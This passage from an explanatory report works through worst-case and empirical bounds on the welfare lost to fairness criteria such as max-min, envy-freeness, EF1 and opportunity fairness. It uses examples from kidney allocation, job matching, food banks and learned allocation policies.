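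The report's max-min criterion compares V_s as it stands and has no such floor. If an older patient gained one year instead of five, equal chances would lose 45 per cent of the welfare. Max-min on years gained would lose 82 per cent, because 91 of the 100 kidneys would go to the patients who benefit least. As the older group's gain shrinks towards zero, the max-min loss approaches 100 per cent. Harsanyi's pneumonia example has the same structure. Anyone who quotes the 11 per cent figure to defend max-min fairness between groups therefore has to check which version is in use and whether the stakes are equal.

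Groups of different sizes also have unequal total stakes, even when each person's stake is the same. Suppose an office can run only one course, and men benefit only from computing while women benefit only from vocational training, by the same amount. With 80 men for every 20 women, always running the computer course gives people 0.8 of the possible benefit on average. Choosing by coin toss, as max-min fairness requires, gives everyone an expected 0.5, a loss of 37.5 per cent. There would be no loss with equal numbers of men and women, and the loss approaches half as the minority shrinks.

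The bounds do not hold without lotteries. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a planner who can either give all the resources to one of two parties or split them. The first option gives that party a utility of 1 and the other nothing, while the split gives each a tiny utility ε. Under max-min fairness, the planner chooses the split and loses nearly all of the total utility. Tossing a coin for all the resources would give each party an expected utility of ½, with no loss in total. An office dealing with large groups rarely needs an explicit lottery, since it can treat 40 per cent of a group as easily as all of it.

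### The cost of avoiding envy

*The efficiency of fair division*, by Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, gives the corresponding figures for goods that can be cut into pieces of any size, with each party's value for the whole set of goods scaled to 1. With two parties, the highest total utility of any allocation is at most 8 − 4√3 (about 1.072) times the highest total under envy-freeness, and at most 9/8 times the highest total when the parties' utilities must be exactly equal.

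As shares, these are 6.7 and 11.1 per cent, the same as the figures for proportional and max-min fairness in the first row of the table. The worst cases are also the same. Caragiannis and colleagues use an example with two goods, A and B. The first party wants only A, and the second puts 73.2 per cent of its value on A and the rest on B. Giving A to the first party and B to the second yields the highest total utility, 1.268. But with two parties, envy-freeness requires each to get at least half of the goods' total value as it values them, so the second party must also get about a third of A, and the total falls to 1.183. Maximising the product of the utilities gives the same division.

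For n parties, Caragiannis and colleagues showed that requiring exact equality can, in the worst case, reduce total welfare by a factor between (n + 1)²/4n, the same as the max-min bound, and n. Their bounds for envy-freeness were roughly √n and n. *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Barman, Bhaskar and Shah, 2020) credits Bertsimas and co-authors with closing this gap. Dividing the goods to maximise Nash welfare is envy-free and loses a factor of order √n, and no envy-free method can guarantee a smaller order of loss. The proportional-fairness columns therefore also give an upper bound on the welfare lost to envy-freeness, as long as the goods are divisible and everyone's total value is scaled to 1.

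When goods such as flats and school places can't be divided, envy can't always be avoided. Caragiannis and colleagues left out every case in which no fair division exists. Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, objected that this excludes problems that arise in practice. They studied criteria that can always be met, such as EF1, under which any party's envy of another would end if one good in the other's share were ignored. For two parties, they showed that the price of EF1 is between 1.143 and 1.155. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Landscape for the Price of Envy-Freeness*, proved that it is exactly 8/7, or about 1.143.

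| Criterion, two parties, indivisible goods | Ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| EF1, values scaled to the same total | 8/7 | 12.5% |
| EFX, values scaled | 3/2 | 33.3% |
| Leximin, values scaled | 3/2 | 33.3% |
| EF1 or EFX, values not scaled | 2 | 50% |

The example behind the 8/7 has three goods. The first party values each at about a third, but the first good slightly less than the other two. The second party values the first good at zero and each of the others at a half. The highest total, about 4/3, comes from giving the second party both of the goods it values. But the first party then gets only its least favourite good, and would envy the second party even if one of the second party's goods were ignored. So the two goods must be split, which lowers the total to about 7/6.

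With many parties, the loss is much larger. In an example by Bei and colleagues, applied to 100 parties and 100 goods, ten parties each want a different ten of the goods and value each of those at 0.1. The other 90 value every good at 0.01. Giving the ten what they want yields a total of 10. Under EF1, each of the 90 has to get a good. Otherwise somebody would have at least two goods, and a party with none would envy them even after one was removed. The best EF1 allocation gives each party one good, for a total of 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. That is a loss of 81 per cent, the same as the formula for proportional fairness gives at n = 100.

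Barman and colleagues proved that the price of EF1 grows no faster than √n when values are scaled. Their method starts from a division with high total welfare and lines up the goods so that each party's share is one unbroken stretch. It then gives each party its favourite good from its stretch and adds more goods step by step, keeping the division EF1. If values aren't scaled, the price can grow in proportion to n.

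These figures describe the best division that passes each test. A division can pass EF1 and still have very low total welfare. If two people each want one of two goods, and each gets the one the other wants, total welfare is zero, yet the division passes EF1 because ignoring a single good ends each person's envy. Bei and colleagues call the loss under the worst fair division the *strong price of fairness*. It is unbounded for EF1, and for leximin with two parties it is 3/2, the same as the ordinary price. A rule that requires EF1 therefore guarantees nothing about welfare unless it also specifies which of the permitted divisions to choose.

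### When the parties are groups

The formulas apply to groups as they do to any other parties, so two groups of equal size and equal stakes lose little welfare. Groups also differ from individuals in ways that can reduce the welfare lost to fairness.

A planner can choose whom to serve within each group. Suppose there are again 100 kidneys, but half the patients in each age group would gain eight years and half would gain two. Giving the kidneys to those who gain most produces 800 years, and each group gets 50 kidneys and 400 years. This policy is envy-free and exactly equal between the groups, so requiring fairness between them does not reduce total welfare. Fairness between individuals would require a lottery among all 200 patients, which yields 500 years on average, a loss of 37.5 per cent. The group criteria avoid this loss because they allow the planner to give no kidneys to the patients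 who would gain only two years.

*The Price of Fairness in Bipartite Matching* (Castera, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2024) studies problems in which a planner matches people from K sensitive groups with jobs. Each person can do only some of the jobs, and every match counts equally. The motivating examples are refugee resettlement and platforms that match migrants with employers.

In this setting, leximin between groups doesn't reduce total welfare. Castera and colleagues prove that if a matching employs fewer people than the maximum, the planner can reassign jobs to employ one more person from some group without any group losing anybody. Such a matching therefore can't be on the Pareto frontier, and leximin always chooses a policy on the frontier. Leximin reduces total welfare in the kidney example only because a kidney is worth more in one group than in the other.

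They then consider a stricter rule, *opportunity fairness*, which requires every group to place the same fraction of the members it could place if it had all the jobs to itself. The worst-case ratio is K − 1, however many people and jobs there are. With two groups the ratio is 1, so the rule does not reduce the total number of people placed. If the two groups want some of the same jobs, the planner can fill every job and divide the contested ones so that both groups reach the same fraction.

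With three groups, nearly half of the total can be lost. Suppose groups A and B can do only the same ten jobs, and group C has 100 jobs that nobody else can do. Alone, the groups could fill 10, 10 and 100 jobs. Because A and B must share equally, each can reach at most half of its maximum, and the rule then limits C to half as well. The planner fills 60 jobs instead of 110. Leximin would fill all 110, with five each for A and B and 100 for C, so the whole loss comes from requiring equality. This is a clear case of levelling down, because leaving 50 of C's jobs empty helps neither A nor B.

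Groups can also be defined by taste. *The Price of Equity with Binary Valuations and Few Agent Types* (Bhaskar, Sethia and colleagues, 2023) treats individuals as the parties but assumes that they fall into r types, with identical preferences within each type. Its criterion requires equal utilities up to one good. If people either want a good or don't, and everyone wants the same number of goods, the worst-case ratio is between r − 1 and r, regardless of the number of people.

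In a version of their example with three types, welfare is lost because one person who goes without limits what everyone else can have. Eleven people want the same ten goods, and two others each want ten goods that nobody else likes. Giving every good to someone who wants it yields a total welfare of 30. But one of the eleven must go without, and under the criterion nobody else may then have more than one useful good. The total falls to 12, and 18 goods go to people who have no use for them. A criterion that compared the average of the eleven with what each of the other two gets would be less severe, though it would still hold those two below what they could have.

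Bhaskar and colleagues also show that this result can fail if extra goods add less value to a person who already has some, as a second flat does for a family. The ratio can then reach a sixth of the number of people, even with only two types. With 60 people, that could mean losing 90 per cent of welfare.

All these prices of fairness are measured in total utility, which favours the utilitarian optimum by construction. Requiring equality up to one good doesn't reduce the highest minimum utility that can be achieved. EF1 doesn't reduce the maximum Nash welfare either, because the division that maximises Nash welfare already satisfies EF1. Someone who gives more weight to the worst-off won't count the whole fall in total utility as a loss.

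### Losses in real allocation problems

Worst cases are a poor guide to a particular hospital or employment service. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* reports results from two transplant studies. Dickerson and co-authors (2014) studied kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They showed that the price of fairness is small in the standard model, and tested two definitions of fairness on real and simulated data. Hasankhani and Khademi (2022) modelled the US heart transplant system and found that the price of fairness was lower under proportional fairness than under max-min fairness, the same ranking as in the worst-case bounds.

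Some of the experiments described earlier allow a similar calculation. In Switzerland, Bearth and colleagues' fairer rule gave unemployed people 0.03 fewer months of employment than the best rule. That loss is 0.2 per cent of the total, or 0.9 per cent of the best rule's improvement on the caseworkers' decisions. Both figures are tiny, but the study put no limit on places, so it is very little help in estimating the loss for an office with 400 places and 1,000 applicants.

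For an office with a fixed budget, it may be more useful to ask how much extra money would make up the loss. At the employment office, the women-first policy produces total gains of $1.0 million, against $1.2 million for training only men. Adding 67 places for men, an increase of 17 per cent, would close the gap. In Kim and colleagues' study of coal plants, protecting the low-poverty group's benefit under a fair policy required up to 50 per cent more money at the smaller budget and up to 20 per cent more at the larger one.

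Percentage welfare losses are hard to compare across studies because they depend on where utility is set to zero. Months in work, years of life and insurance claims have different natural zeros, and adding a positive constant to everyone's utility lowers the percentage loss without changing anybody's treatment. Adding a constant doesn't change the absolute loss per person or what each group gains or loses.

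### When people or goods arrive over time

All these results assume a planner who sees every person and every good at once. A food bank, however, has to hand out today's donation before it knows what will arrive tomorrow or who will ask for it. This adds to the welfare loss even when the planner knows exactly what everybody wants.

Suppose a driver takes 10,000 portions of food through a city and expects 10,000 households, give or take about 100. If everyone gets a full portion and 10,100 households turn up, the last 100 get nothing and envy everybody served before them. To be fairly sure of reaching everyone with equal portions, the driver can cut each portion by 2 per cent, which leaves enough for 10,200 households. On an average day, about 200 of these smaller portions are then left over. Equal treatment therefore leaves about 2 per cent of the food undistributed, a loss the driver could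 avoid by knowing the number of households in advance.

Allowing a little envy can reduce the van's waste. Let L be the largest permitted difference between two households' portions. When t households are still to come, the uncertainty about their number is roughly √t, and changing each of their portions by L saves or uses up L × t portions. This adjustment can absorb the uncertainty as long as L × t is at least √t, which holds until about 1/L² households remain. The uncertainty is then about 1/L portions.

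| Permitted difference between portions | Households left when adjustment stops working | Portions at risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | all 10,000 | about 100 |
| 1/20 of a portion | 400 | about 20 |
| 1/10 of a portion | 100 | about 10 |

This argument gives only rough sizes, but it shows how envy trades off against waste in the problem Sinclair and co-authors study. Halving the envy doubles the waste, until the waste reaches the level it would have with no adjustment. The trade-off also matters for sensitive groups when the order of arrival isn't random. If people with jobs come in the evening, and men are more likely than women to have jobs, a van that cuts portions late in the day gives men less on average, even though every household faces the same rule.

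A second loss of welfare arises when the planner doesn't know what the goods are worth to people. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2024), in *Honor Among Bandits*, study a food bank that receives items of a limited number of types, one at a time, and must immediately give each item to one of several food pantries. The food bank learns how much a pantry values an item only by giving that pantry the item. Before each item arrives, the food bank sets each pantry's probability of getting each type. These probabilities must be *envy-free in expectation*, meaning that no pantry, going by its true average values, would prefer another's probabilities.

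The food bank has to avoid envy before it has learned the pantries' values. It can always do this by giving every pantry the same chance of every item, since then no pantry can envy another, whatever the values are. Procaccia and colleagues' algorithm uses this policy to explore, then estimates the values. It finds the probabilities with the highest total value that are envy-free even after allowing for errors in the estimates, and uses them from then on.

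If the algorithm explores for the first N of T items, the errors in its estimates are of order 1/√N. The welfare loss is then of order N from exploring and of order T/√N from using imperfect estimates afterwards. The total is smallest when N is about T^(2/3), which makes the total loss of order T^(2/3) too. Procaccia and colleagues prove that their algorithm achieves this loss up to logarithmic factors, and that no other algorithm can do better in general. The loss per item falls as 1/T^(1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many items, ignoring constants.

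Other researchers have found that when the best policy satisfies its constraint with room to spare, the loss can be of order √T. At a million items, again ignoring constants, that is a loss of 0.1 per cent per item rather than 1 per cent. The best envy-free policy often has no such room, because it leaves some pantry exactly indifferent between its own treatment and another's.

The guarantee applies to probabilities, so chance still produces envy. Procaccia and colleagues show that envy over what pantries actually receive can be of order √T, and that no algorithm can reliably prevent this when values are unknown. They also assume that every pantry values every type of item at or above a known minimum. Without this assumption, learning may be impossible.

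The small size of real programmes is a more practical obstacle. In one set of food donations that Procaccia and colleagues cite, 277 organisations shared 1,760 donations over five months, about six each. That is too few to learn how much an organisation values several kinds of food, let alone without causing envy. Pooling organisations of the same kind would speed up learning but would ignore differences between them.

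### Three losses in one figure

Procaccia and colleagues compare their algorithm with the best envy-free policy that a fully informed planner could choose, so their loss includes only the welfare lost because the policy must be learned, not the welfare lost to envy-freeness itself. Bertsimas and colleagues assume a fully informed planner, so their bounds cover only the welfare lost to fairness. Most studies of learned policies report a single gap between an unrestricted policy and a fair one, and that gap can have three sources.

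Write V* for the highest average outcome under any policy, V*_B for the highest when the policy may not use group membership, V*_BF for the highest when it must also meet the fairness criterion, and V(π̂) for the true average under the policy that the program actually learned. Then

V* − V(π̂) = (V* − V*_B) + (V*_B − V*_BF) + (V*_BF − V(π̂)).

The first bracket is the welfare lost to the ban, the second is the loss from the criterion under the ban, and the third is the loss from estimating from limited records.

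The first two brackets can't be negative, but how the loss divides between them depends on the order in which the criteria are imposed. In the student-loan example where only men with high grades gain from a loan, the average is 1 with no restriction, 0.8 if decisions must be action-fair, and 2/3 if they must also be max-min fair. (Action fairness is stricter than the ban because it also requires equal rates.) In that order, action fairness lowers the average by 0.2 and max-min fairness lowers it by another 0.13. But the unrestricted policy was already max-min fair, so if max-min fairness is imposed first, it causes no loss and action fairness accounts for the whole third. The first order suits an office already bound by discrimination law, and the second suits a legislature deciding whether to pass it.

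FairPol's simulated loans have the same structure, so the fall from 1.24 to 0.73 under max-min fairness isn't due to that criterion alone. Conversely, the gender-blind rule in the student-award study lowered the share of finalists in start-ups from 30.0 to 28.6 per cent without imposing any criterion on the groups' outcomes. This loss of about 5 per cent came from the ban on using gender, but a reader told only that a fair policy did 5 per cent worse would probably attribute it to equality between the groups.

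Estimation error is harder to spot, because it also distorts the reported welfare loss. In the first kidney example, max-min fairness on years gained actually reduces welfare by 33 per cent. Suppose the hospital misjudges the older patients' gain of five years.

| Estimated gain for an older patient | Kidneys for younger patients | Reported loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 20 | 60% | 40% |
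| 5 years (correct) | 33 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 years | 44 | 11% | 28% |

With the estimate of eight years, the hospital gives the younger patients more kidneys than the criterion allows. The total is therefore higher than under the true max-min policy, and the third bracket is negative. The report then understates the welfare lost to fairness, while the older group gets 278 years instead of the 333 it should get. If a study reported only the average, this mistake would look like a success.

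Such mistakes are most likely for small groups. Chance also inflates the estimated welfare of the unrestricted policy, because the program chose that policy for its high estimate. If the study then uses the same records to calculate the welfare loss from fairness, it compares the fair policy with a benchmark that is too high and overstates the loss.

A study can separate the three losses by training four policies: one with no restriction, one with only the ban, one with only the criterion, and one with both. Comparing them on records not used in training avoids overstating their performance. A study can measure the estimation loss directly only in simulations, where the true best policy is known. Otherwise, it can estimate the loss roughly by repeating the training with more and more records and watching how the averages change. If the gap between the fair policy and the unrestricted one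 keeps shrinking as records are added, part of the original gap came from having too little data on the smaller group.
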